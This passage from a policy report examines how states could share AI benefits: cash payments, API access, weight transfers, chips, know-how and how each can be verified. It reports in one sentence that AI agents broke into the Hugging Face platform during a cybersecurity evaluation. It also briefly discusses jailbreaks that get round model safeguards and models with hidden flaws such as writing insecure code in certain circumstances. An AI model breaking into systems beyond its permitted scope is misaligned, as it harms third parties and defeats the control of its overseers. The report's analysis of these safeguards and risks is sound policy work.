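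Most public wealth funds exist for a country's own citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Norway's, which held more than $1 trillion in 2020 and invests oil income for present and future generations. The American proposal for a public commission with voting shares in AI companies is also meant to protect Americans. Such a fund shares benefits internationally only if its rules send some of the income abroad, and the citizens who own it may resist that as they resist foreign aid.

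### Whether cash needs the least verification

The argument that cash needs less verification than any other benefit has three premises: anyone can work out the sum from accounts, the receiver has nothing to prove, and money gives nobody a dangerous capability. Harack and colleagues accept that a state receiving cash may have nothing to prove, but they do not examine how anyone would check the payment.

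**Some payments can be checked from accounts.** If a treaty promises Ghana a fixed €50 million a year, a bank statement is enough to show whether it was paid. Payments under the Windfall Clause are nearly as easy to check, because the amount a company owes depends on its total worldwide profit and an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. Moving profit between subsidiaries does not change the group's total, and auditors already check the accounts of listed companies.

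A share of tax revenue is much harder to check, because a country taxes mainly the profit that companies report there. Suppose a developer earns €10 billion from its models, but a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the patents and charges the parent €8 billion for using them. The developer then reports a profit of €2 billion in its home country. At a tax rate of 20%, the home country collects €400 million instead of €2 billion. If it has promised a tenth of this tax to poorer countries, they receive €40 million instead of €200 million, even though it has kept its promise. The problem is common enough that the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a chapter on the international effects of corporate tax, including how reported income responds to differences in tax rates.

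A promise to share "AI profit" must also define which profit comes from AI. Of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue last quarter, $107.6 billion came from its data centre business, so counting all its profit as AI profit would be roughly fair. A company that uses AI to choose which adverts people see has no natural line between AI profit and other profit. It could charge the full cost of its data centres to an AI division, which would then report a loss, while the advertising division kept the gains. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem by counting profit from any source, but a company could then owe money for a windfall that had little to do with AI.

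Existing tax cooperation shows roughly what a proper check would involve. Under rules developed by the OECD, multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue report their revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets for each country. The home tax authority passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the group operates, if they have an exchange agreement. Tax authorities could then easily spot, for example, an €8 billion profit in a country where the group has a dozen employees.

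But these reports do not separate AI from a company's other business, and the rules require tax authorities to keep them confidential and use them mainly for assessing tax risks. A poor country where the developer has no office would normally not receive one. A sharing treaty would need a new right of access, or an independent auditor who could see the reports and certify the sum to both sides. This is feasible and less intrusive than inspecting a data centre, but it requires more than reading a company's published accounts.

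A government that receives an unconditional gift has nothing to prove, but senders often attach conditions, and their taxpayers may insist on them. Suppose a donor gives a government €50 million for clinics. The government had already set aside €40 million for the same clinics, which it now spends on roads. It can produce genuine receipts for €50 million of clinics, although the gift has increased spending on them by only €10 million. To discover this, the donor would need to know what the government would have spent without the gift, and receipts don't show that.

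A donor can avoid the problem by dropping the condition, or by paying for something the government would clearly not have bought otherwise. It can also pay through an independent distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues list safeguards for such a distributor, including written reasons for major decisions, a second person's approval for each transaction, rewards for whistleblowers and outside review. The distributor, rather than the receiving state, then has to prove that the money was well spent.

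Cash does not itself give the receiver a dangerous capability, but it can buy anything for sale, including chips. This flexibility makes cash attractive to receivers, but it also means that a sender that refuses to supply chips and sends cash instead may still end up paying for them. At €25,000 a chip, €50 million would buy 2,000 chips. Two such payments would cover the estimated $78 million cost of GPT-4's compute, though not the engineers and data.

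This objection is limited because cash does not lift export controls, so a state that could not legally buy advanced chips before the payment still cannot. The existing checks on chip sales still apply, and the sender does not need separate checks on its money. A government with a budget of €20 billion could also have found €50 million for chips without help. The risk is greater with very large payments, such as a share of the $259 billion in the earlier example, or where smugglers can get around the controls. Paying households directly would reduce the risk, since few will buy data centre chips, although their government could still tax part of the money.

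So the claim is true of a fixed, unconditional payment of moderate size, but less true if the parties link the payment to AI profits or attach conditions. Yet one of the main reasons to share AI income is to give receivers part of an unexpected boom, which a fixed sum doesn't do. States could promise a fixed minimum that anyone can check and add a variable payment based on the worldwide profits of named companies, though no audit can show that the sender will pay next year.

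### Who gets the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether each state should get an equal share, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer states should get more. If the $259 billion were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would receive about $1.3 billion. That is more than $130,000 for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people and less than a dollar for each person in India. Split equally among everyone in the world, the money would come to about $31 each. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $370.

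Within a country, the main choice is between paying the government and paying people directly. A government can build power lines and hospitals, which no household can buy, and it can claim the right to set its country's priorities. Dennis and colleagues note that people may reasonably object to outsiders deciding how to allocate large sums inside a country. But a government may use the money for political ends, and citizens may never learn how much arrived.

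O'Keefe and colleagues describe a company's failed attempt to share its profits in the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits, and the people it was meant to help had no say in the decision.

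Direct payments avoid a refusal of that kind, and organisations such as GiveDirectly already specialise in them. Such payments require a reliable way to reach people and to identify them, so that nobody collects twice. Mobile payments would miss the many poor people who do not own a phone. For payments of a few hundred dollars a year, registering people in person would probably be worth the cost. If each person received $31, registration could use up much of the money, and a public project such as a rural power line might do more good.

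## Access to finished AI systems

A country can also gain from AI by using models that others have built. It can access them through an API, download published weights, or receive a confidential transfer, in which another state gives it a copy of the weights and it promises to guard that copy.

| | API access | Confidential transfer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The owner | The sender and the receiver | Anyone who downloads them |
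| Who pays for computing | The owner, which recovers the cost through fees or a subsidy | The receiver | Each user |
| Can the sender withdraw access? | Yes, within hours | It can stop updates and demand deletion, but cannot be sure that no copy remains | No |
| What the sender has to prove | That it serves the promised model and does not copy users' data | That this is the promised model, trained as described | Nothing, unless it wants credit under a treaty |
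| What the receiver has to prove | That it does not resell or misuse access | That nobody steals, passes on or misuses the model | Nothing |

Published weights are free to download but expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open model, needs eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each. That comes to about $256,000 before servers, electricity and staff.

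Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants an AI assistant for nurses in rural clinics, who would consult it ten million times a year. If each consultation uses 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, DeepSeek's own API would have cost about $11,000 a year at early 2025 prices, and Anthropic's API for Claude 3.5 Sonnet about $135,000. Compared with using DeepSeek's API, the ministry's chips would take more than 20 years to pay for themselves, far longer than they would stay useful.

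Lower cost is seldom the main reason to run a model locally. Solaiman and colleagues point to other advantages: sensitive data stays private, and users can adapt the model freely and keep the same version for as long as they want.

### Proving that each side keeps its promise

A sender that has promised API access could save money by secretly sending some requests to a smaller model. The ministry could submit the same hundred medical questions every week and look for a drop in quality. This would catch a crude substitution, but answers vary between attempts, and the sender might learn to recognise the test. Harack and colleagues suggest that the sender's hardware could supply several independent streams of evidence that it is running in the agreed configuration and that nobody has altered it. These checks need special equipment in the data centre.

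The same evidence would have to show that nobody copies data without the receiver's permission. This is harder to establish by other means, because copying a patient record leaves the original unchanged. The requirement can also conflict with the sender's security measures. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards and stop attacks. A health ministry might have good reason to refuse this. An agreement would have to state which data the sender keeps, for how long, and who may read it.

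The receiver has to show that it does not resell or misuse its access. The ministry could give each nurse a login and report the total number of requests. If 5,000 nurses normally make 10 million requests a year, a jump to 50 million would suggest that somebody is selling access. Another form of misuse is distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. This is harder to detect, because a modest amount could pass for ordinary use.

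With a confidential transfer, most of the burden moves to the receiver. Harack and colleagues expect the sender to provide evidence about how it trained and adjusted the model. The receiver would need controls on its staff, data centres and networks, and might have to regulate any private companies that handle the weights. A model the size of DeepSeek v3, about 1.3 terabytes, fits on a portable drive, so a thief could carry it out of the building and the sender would have no direct way to notice.

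Few health ministries could protect a model well enough for confidential transfer, and few would need to, because a developer could probably publish any model that is safe enough for thousands of clinics. Sending a model that is too dangerous to publish means trusting a foreign government with it permanently. Confidential transfer therefore suits a few cases, such as close allies that want a powerful model for secret work and already have secure data centres.

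### Limits on what the receiver can do

A sender can give partial access to its AI systems. It can offer a model made for one purpose, or one that is one to three generations behind its best. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers. It can also monitor use, limit the speed or the number of copies running at once, and keep the right to end the service. Each of these limits would have some drawback for the Zambian ministry.

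| Limit | Risk it reduces | What the ministry might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model only | Help with hacking or fraud | Help with budgets, drug supplies and translation |
| Older model | Dangerous abilities that only new models have | Accuracy in rare or complicated cases |
| Filters on answers | Instructions for growing dangerous microbes | Some answers during an anthrax outbreak |
| Monitoring | Misuse that gets past the filters | Privacy of patient records |
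| Speed limits | Automated attacks and distillation on a large scale | Capacity during an epidemic, when all clinics need help at once |
| Right to end access | Further misuse after the sender discovers it | Confidence to plan services around the model |

An older model with filters would probably suit this ministry well. Most of its nurses' questions will be about malaria, pneumonia and pregnancy, and an older model can help with those. Speed limits are a bigger problem, because the ministry needs the most capacity in an emergency. The agreement could set a low limit for ordinary weeks and let the ministry raise it during an outbreak. The sender could check afterwards that the outbreak was real.

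The word "medical" also needs a definition. A sender could train a small model mainly on medical text or build a medical application on a general model. The application may be more capable, but someone who gets past its instructions can access all the information in the general model.

Most of these limits work only while the owner runs the model. Once the receiver has the weights, it can remove filters, retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and run as many copies as its chips allow. Sharing only an older or narrower model is a more effective limit after a transfer, because the receiver would have to add the missing abilities itself.

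### What cyber evaluations imply for the strongest models

The argument for keeping control is strongest for models that are good at breaking into computer systems. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But Anthropic expects somebody eventually will, and suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. It therefore relies partly on detecting attacks and shutting them down.

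A government that received Fable's weights would have the model without that protection. For models of this strength, the tests support monitored API access and count against both confidential transfer and publication.

The events of July 2026 do not support keeping strong AI models in their home countries. During a cybersecurity evaluation that month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigators then used a Chinese model. The break-in shows that strong models are hard to contain, even for their developer, and that organisations outside the leading laboratories need capable models to defend themselves.

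Providers can give different users different versions of a system. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has the same underlying abilities as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, and the company offers it only to selected organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports plans to extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In Zambia, for example, nurses could use an older model, while a few security specialists could use the strongest one to look for flaws in hospital networks.

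The timing of access also matters. The EU obtained Mythos about two months after the first American organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. During those months, American defenders could find and repair flaws with a tool that European defenders lacked.

### Why nobody can verify continuity in advance

A check can establish what a sender is doing now or did recently, but not whether Zambia's nurses will still have their AI assistant in three years. That depends on future decisions, some by people who are not yet in office. Harack and colleagues therefore treat continuity as a matter of political commitment.

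On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. An inspector who had visited its data centres that morning would have found the right models running properly and a company that intended to keep selling them.

The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Fable returned worldwide at the start of July. According to Axios, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

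Britain had a similar experience with early access for safety testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. By 11 October the White House had reversed its position, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If a close ally's access can change twice in a few weeks, a poorer country with less influence should not assume its own access is secure.

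The June order did limited damage, and AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not significantly worse off in the short term. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a ministry using an older one would have noticed nothing. Older models may therefore be safer for the receiver as well as the sender, because a government has less reason to cut them off suddenly.

### Remedies for withdrawn access

T7's February 2026 paper for the G7 calls for enforceable guarantees of access to computing, data, models and platforms, backed by shared public infrastructure, binding rules and a wider range of suppliers. Not all of these measures would have helped in June.

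Binding rules are the most doubtful option. Trade agreements commonly let a state set aside its obligations to protect national security, and the US government gave national security as the reason for its order. A guarantee with that exception would not have kept Fable running, and the US would be unlikely to sign a guarantee that lacked the exception.

Even an exemption for Zambians might have failed, because an exemption helps only if the company can quickly tell who qualifies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic shut out everyone instead of trying to separate its users by nationality.

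A more modest guarantee is more likely to succeed. The sender could keep the right to withdraw its newest model at once but promise to leave the previous one running for a year. It could also place $5 million with a neutral bank, which would pay the ministry if access ended early. The money could cover the ministry's move to another model, though it would not deter a large state from ending access if that state believed its security was at risk.

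Shared infrastructure would give stronger protection if it held the weights. The G7 could keep a copy in a jointly run data centre outside the sending state, or a neutral body could store the weights and release them only if the sender broke its promise. Either arrangement would need chips ready to run the model. It would also have the security problems of a confidential transfer, so a sender would probably accept it only for an older model.

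The remaining remedy is to depend on no single sender. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that middle powers combine less advanced models of their own with several different import deals for the best ones. Zambia's ministry could write its software to work with more than one model, and keep an open model on its own server for emergencies. Using two American suppliers would give little protection, because one order from Washington could stop both. The backup might give worse answers, but this is the most dependable remedy because it doesn't rely on the sender's good faith.

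Access through membership of a favoured group is much less dependable. In June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A US programme of the same name already gives selected companies early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how it works. A country on such a list would need to know who can remove it, why, and with how much notice.

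### Subsidies and regional prices

Even reliable access is of little use to people who cannot afford it. Governments could subsidise it, as donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. So far, governments have provided little money. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. That would have paid for about 33,000 one-year ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Export finance is also mostly credit, which the buyer has to repay.

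Companies can also charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues found no leading developer that did so. They doubted that large discounts would be easy, because some developers were already losing money and because customers in rich countries could use a virtual private network to appear to be in poorer ones.

Prices in India have since changed. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go there in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, about $4.60, when ChatGPT Plus cost 1,999 rupees. Go had fewer features than Plus, so at first it was a cheaper product rather than a lower price for the same one. In January 2026 OpenAI began selling Go in the United States for $8, which meant Indians were paying a little over half the American price for the same plan. From November 2025, OpenAI also gave a free year of Go to people in India who signed up during a promotion, and Google offered 18 months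 of its Pro plan free to customers of the Indian telephone company Jio.

Companies have therefore introduced regional pricing without a treaty, at least for chat applications in India. The country has hundreds of millions of potential customers, which gives companies a reason to compete there that they do not have in Malawi or Laos. The free offers also run out, and then people have to pay or stop using the service. A ChatGPT subscription does not include API access, so an Indian firm that wants to build a tool for hospitals has to pay for that separately. Public subsidies would do most good in small, poor markets and for API access, where companies have less reason to discount on their own.

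### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers have given other countries access to strong models without any agreement. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which carries a report from the state news agency Xinhua, presents models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a way to close the "intelligence gap" for less developed nations. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes an industrial strategy compatible with that account, in which low prices and open weights attract users, their work improves the models, and the better models attract more users.

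Leading open models take two to five months to reach scores similar to those of the best closed models, and in some uses they cost about a tenth as much, according to Hugging Face figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). In one test of web page design, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5. Its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

The largest open models are still difficult for a poor country to run. By July 2026, the largest Chinese one had 2.78 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per parameter, plus the extra fifth of memory that Solaiman and colleagues allow for running a model, it would need 24 H200 chips, which would cost about $770,000 at their early 2025 prices. Most users will therefore rent access from a company that runs the model. That company can cut them off, but if many companies can host the same weights,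 users can switch to another.

Several measures show wide uptake, though each has gaps:

- By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese open language models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).
- Of 1,845 models that South Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used a Chinese model as their base, up from 22% in 2025. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, takes these figures from a South Korean think tank.
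- In one week of August 2026, customers of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, used 34.25 trillion tokens from Chinese models and 9.17 trillion from American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026).

Downloads are the weakest of these measures, because software can download the same model repeatedly and many people never use what they download. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that across Hugging Face, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. *The ATOM Report* partly avoids this problem by selecting the language models that matter for adoption. OpenRouter measures actual use, but it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Korean figures are the best evidence that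 developers build on Chinese models, though South Korea is a rich country. None of these figures measures how much people in low-income countries have gained.

The first security objection concerns misuse. Solaiman and colleagues note that nobody can readily monitor a model on a user's own machine, so a criminal can adapt it and use it unobserved. If open models are two to five months behind closed ones in hacking as well, which general tests do not establish, restricting a closed model delays misuse by only a few months. That delay is still valuable if defenders in many countries can use it to repair their systems, but much less so if only American organisations have access to the model.

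Another objection is that a model may contain hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances. Running the model locally keeps patient records from the Chinese developer but does not remove such flaws, and testers cannot try every request. Zambia's ministry could reduce the danger by isolating the model from other hospital systems and having staff review any code it writes. The ministry should take the same precautions with an American model, whose weights it usually could not inspect.

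Luong objects that wide adoption increases China's influence by strengthening its position in AI and the industries that use it. The US government has more reason to worry about this than a ministry that wants affordable software. American restrictions may also add to China's influence. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* warns that broad or unpredictable limits could push allies to build their own models or move closer to China.

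The main weakness of this kind of sharing for the receiving country is that nobody has promised to continue it. Zambia can keep a copy of Kimi K3 for as long as it has machines to run it, but it has no right to the next version. If Moonshot AI keeps that version closed, by choice or because the Chinese government tells it to, Zambia will still have a working model, but it will slowly fall behind newer ones.

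## Chips, computing time and know-how

A country that has no right to anyone else's next model can try to build its own if it has the development resources. Unlike access, these resources let the receiver decide what to make with them. With API access, a company in Senegal can build a service on a foreign model, but it has few ways to improve the model if it handles Wolof badly. With chips, data and engineers, the company can train a model on recordings of Wolof speakers. Dennis and colleagues suggest that local developers may be more motivated to work on regional health problems and local farming practices, and could design systems for places with patchy internet.

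### The same chips can build a model or run one

The line between resources and access is hard to draw for chips. Suppose Senegal receives 500 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips would do:

500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so repeating it on these chips would take about three years. Senegal could train a smaller model from scratch in 90 days, or adapt an existing open model much faster. It could instead use the chips to run 62 copies of DeepSeek v3, at eight chips a copy. Senegal would then be using them only to access a Chinese model, although a treaty would probably record the shipment as a development resource.

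A sender that wants to let the recipient run models but not train them could try delivering 62 separate servers without the equipment to link them. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly over a very fast network, while each copy of a finished model needs only its own small group of chips. But Senegal might buy the linking equipment elsewhere, and Harack and colleagues deliberately take the pessimistic view that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss.

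Running a model can also help to build a new one. Dennis and colleagues describe how developers use strong models to produce synthetic data, or artificial training examples. Senegal's copies of DeepSeek could answer questions by day and write training examples at night. The distinction between running and building models therefore describes the receiver's choices better than it describes the equipment. A country with its own chips can start building models whenever it has the people and data, without asking the sender.

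### Owning chips and renting time on them

A sender can ship chips, give remote access to them, or use one of two arrangements in between. An American company could run a data centre in the receiving country, or an agency of the receiving state could manage part of a data centre in the sending state. Harack and colleagues call the second arrangement access through a receiver-controlled intermediary.

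| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | How the benefit can end | Most likely form of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | The receiver | The sender refuses parts, updates and replacements, but the chips keep working | Somebody resells or smuggles the chips |
| Foreign company's data centre in the receiving country | The company | The company or its government stops the service | A forbidden customer rents time under another name |
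| Section of a data centre in the sending state, managed by the receiver | Usually a company in the sending state | The sender cuts the connection | The managing agency lets outsiders in |
| Ordinary cloud account | The cloud company | The company closes the account | The customer resells computing time |

Whether it is cheaper to buy or rent chips depends mostly on how much they are used. Suppose a chip costs $32,000, and its share of servers, networking, building and electricity costs another $16,000 over four years. If a cloud company charges $3 an hour for the same chip, the $48,000 total would pay for 16,000 hours, or 46% of the four years. A university that trains models for three months a year would pay about $26,000 to rent the chip over that period. A hospital service that runs day and night would do better to buy, if it has reliable power and people who can repair the machines.

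Renting also carries a currency risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that providers set their prices in US dollars. If Senegal's university has a fixed budget in local currency, and that currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the university can afford a fifth less computing.

A country that owns its chips is safer from a sudden change of policy than one that rents computing time. The sender can withdraw remote computing within hours, as it can API access. Shipped chips continue to work, but newer chips will do more with the same electricity, so the benefit fades over several years if the sender refuses to sell replacements. A foreign company's data centre gives each side some power over the other, because the company can stop the service and the host state might seize the building. Harack and colleagues note the risk of seizure for any resource on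 the territory of a state that leaves an agreement.

Chips can be diverted without leaving the location required by the export licence, because a company that cannot legally buy advanced chips can rent them from a data centre in a third country. In November 2026, the US government responded with a rule that limits sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, to make it harder for companies based in countries such as China to train advanced models on American chips elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

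The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. A Brazilian university that wants chips for research may wait longer because of what other buyers in the country might do.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

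According to Harack and colleagues, states could already verify an agreement to share chips, if the sender can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. The checks establish different things, and some are much closer to use than others.

A chip registry would list each advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. Inspectors could pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and somebody has sold 200 of them. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A sample of 150 raises the chance to 95%. But if only one eight-chip server is missing, a sample of 100 has an 8% chance of including any of its chips. Sampling would therefore catch a theft large enough to train a big model, but probably not the loss of a single server, which is enough to run a stolen model.

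The receiving state might want a registry too. It can count the chips on arrival if the sender has promised 500, but if the sender has promised 2% of all the advanced chips its companies make, the receiver needs to know the total. Harack and colleagues suggest supply chain controls, perhaps with a registry, to verify the total and to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. No international registry exists yet.

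Location checks could work over the internet. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The check also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another machine. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, but a sharing agreement would need every owner to use it.

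Physical inspection is the most familiar of these methods. American export officials already visit some foreign buyers to check whether sensitive goods are where they should be, but no international body has inspectors for AI chips. Inspectors can count chips and look for broken seals, but they cannot tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is training a weapons model or translating school books.

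Customer records at cloud providers can show who is renting chips. The November rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including direct or indirect ownership by people in embargoed countries. Such "know your customer" rules come from banking and, as in banking, customers can evade them by splitting up their business. A company that needs 4,000 chips can set up four subsidiaries and have each rent 1,000 from a different provider, so that every provider sees a customer of ordinary size. Providers would have to compare records to notice the pattern, and their customers might reasonably regard that as a breach of confidence.

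Rules about what the chips may compute are the hardest to check. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A large training run usually keeps the same group of chips busy for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day where its users are. But a customer could disguise one as the other. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about data centre computing, though they might be able to after about five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a secure facility that both sides trust.

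Some proposals would build enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence. The sender could then disable chips after shipping them, so the receiver would lose much of the advantage of owning them. A 2024 proposal from T20 Brasil, part of the network of think tanks that advises the G20, would rule out remote control of hardware without consensus. Harack and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which several parties hold parts of the licensing key. If any three of five holders could renew Senegal's licence, the sender could not switch off the chips on its own, and Senegal could not keep them running on its own after breaking the agreement. But if renewal needed all five, any one holder could stop the chips by refusing.

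With remote computing, the receiver has the same worries about quality and privacy as with API access. Timing a test calculation would reveal whether the chips are slower than promised, but only evidence from the hardware itself could show that nobody copies the receiver's data.

### Knowledge and the problem of the missing page

Knowledge can't be counted, so it needs different checks. Training know-how can include a model's code and design, the hardware settings and the steps of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Dennis and colleagues report that developers rarely share everything another team would need to repeat the process, because this information is central to many companies' business.

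Harack and colleagues distinguish authentic information from complete information. Information is authentic if it is true as far as the sender knows and comes from an agreed process. It is complete if the sender has shared everything relevant that it promised to share.

Suppose an American laboratory gives a university in Dakar a 40-page method for training speech models. The university can check that the method is genuine by repeating some of the experiments, questioning the researchers, examining the laboratory's records if the agreement allows it, or comparing the method with what trusted partners know. None of these checks works in every case. A full training run may cost too much to repeat, and researchers in a secretive programme may say only what their employer permits.

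Completeness is harder to verify because the university can test only the pages it has, and would have to establish that no others exist. Harack and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. The sender could do all research of a certain kind in named facilities, with a limited number of people and a reporting system that covers them all. Or it could provide several independent kinds of evidence, which would be hard to falsify consistently. Few companies would accept either for the sake of a university course or a small aid project.

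In a more practical agreement, the laboratory might promise that its method, run on 100 chips for 30 days, produces a model that gets at most 10% of Wolof words wrong. If the university's model gets 18% wrong, either a step is missing or the university has made a mistake, and the laboratory would have to help find out which. This doesn't prove that the laboratory has shared everything it knows, but it helps the university get a working model.

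The history of nuclear weapons shows why a state might share knowledge with an enemy. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Harack and colleagues recount how the United States chose to share this technology with the Soviet Union to help it centralise control of its weapons. The decision made sense because the lock does not make a bomb more powerful, while an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans.

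When the United States considered sharing similar lock technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that the Americans could use it to block Pakistan's own weapons. Nobody found a way to settle the question, because a test could show that a lock opens with the right code but not that it has no hidden function. A state receiving such locks can reduce this fear by learning how they work and building its own. A state that receives advanced chips usually can't build its own, which is one reason to take its objections to remote switches seriously.

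A sender can stop sharing new information, but it cannot take back what the receiver's engineers have already learned. Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to require the receiver to protect the knowledge from theft and not to pass it on or use it for forbidden purposes. These promises are hard to check, because an engineer could explain a method to a friend at a military laboratory without leaving signs such as a missing chip or unusual server activity. The sender therefore has to decide in advance whether it could accept the worst likely use. That favours sharing methods for making models safer over methods for making them stronger, although some methods do both.

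States may fail to share information even when everyone would benefit from sharing it. Harack and colleagues compare a possible duty to report newly discovered AI hazards with the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. Despite those regulations, states have not consistently reported what they knew during major health emergencies.

### Training people

Training programmes transfer knowledge through people, who may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite data from 2022 suggesting that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. Leading companies can pay top researchers more than $1 million a year, which no university in Dakar can match. If a programme spends €40,000 on each of 100 engineers and 20 of them stay, it has spent €200,000 per engineer who remains. This measure may be too harsh, since some of those who leave will send money home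 or return with better skills, but it shows why local jobs matter as much as courses.

The sender can easily prove that 100 people attended a course, but proving that they learned what the agreement promised is harder. Harack and colleagues expect skill to be more difficult to confirm than the content of a document. One option is a practical examination, such as adapting an open model to a new language with a fixed amount of computing time. The sender may also want to limit what graduates can pass on. Such limits would be reasonable for a course on securing sensitive models but excessive for one on ordinary programming.

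Large-scale training has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency trains people in its member states through technical cooperation projects. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned an innovation laboratory in Nairobi, Kenya, as part of a $1 billion digital programme. Such a laboratory gives engineers a place to work after their training, but also makes them more likely to build on Microsoft's products.

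### American export packages

On 16 November 2026, the day it announced the rule on foreign data centres, the US Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad under a programme that President Trump had ordered in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320. The American AI Exports Program is now called the American SI Exports Program because the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

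Companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the 33 successful groups. Each group had to offer a "full stack", meaning everything from hardware and data to models, security and applications. The packages exclude Chinese companies and technology, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

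Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, writes that American diplomats will offer the chosen groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The companies also get faster reviews of export licences and priority for federal financing. Pillsbury, another law firm, names the Export-Import Bank as one possible source of finance, through ExportAI, an initiative the bank launched in May 2026.

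Because the buyer still pays, whether this counts as benefit sharing depends on what it adds to ordinary trade. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A rich buyer mainly gets its licence sooner, while a poorer one might gain more from the financing, which it would still have to repay, if the terms are better than a commercial bank's.

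A full package saves the buyer from finding each part separately. It also makes later changes harder, because the buyer's chips, models and security may all come from partners in one group. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for single deals without offering every layer. That suits a country that wants American chips but plans to run an open model or train its own.

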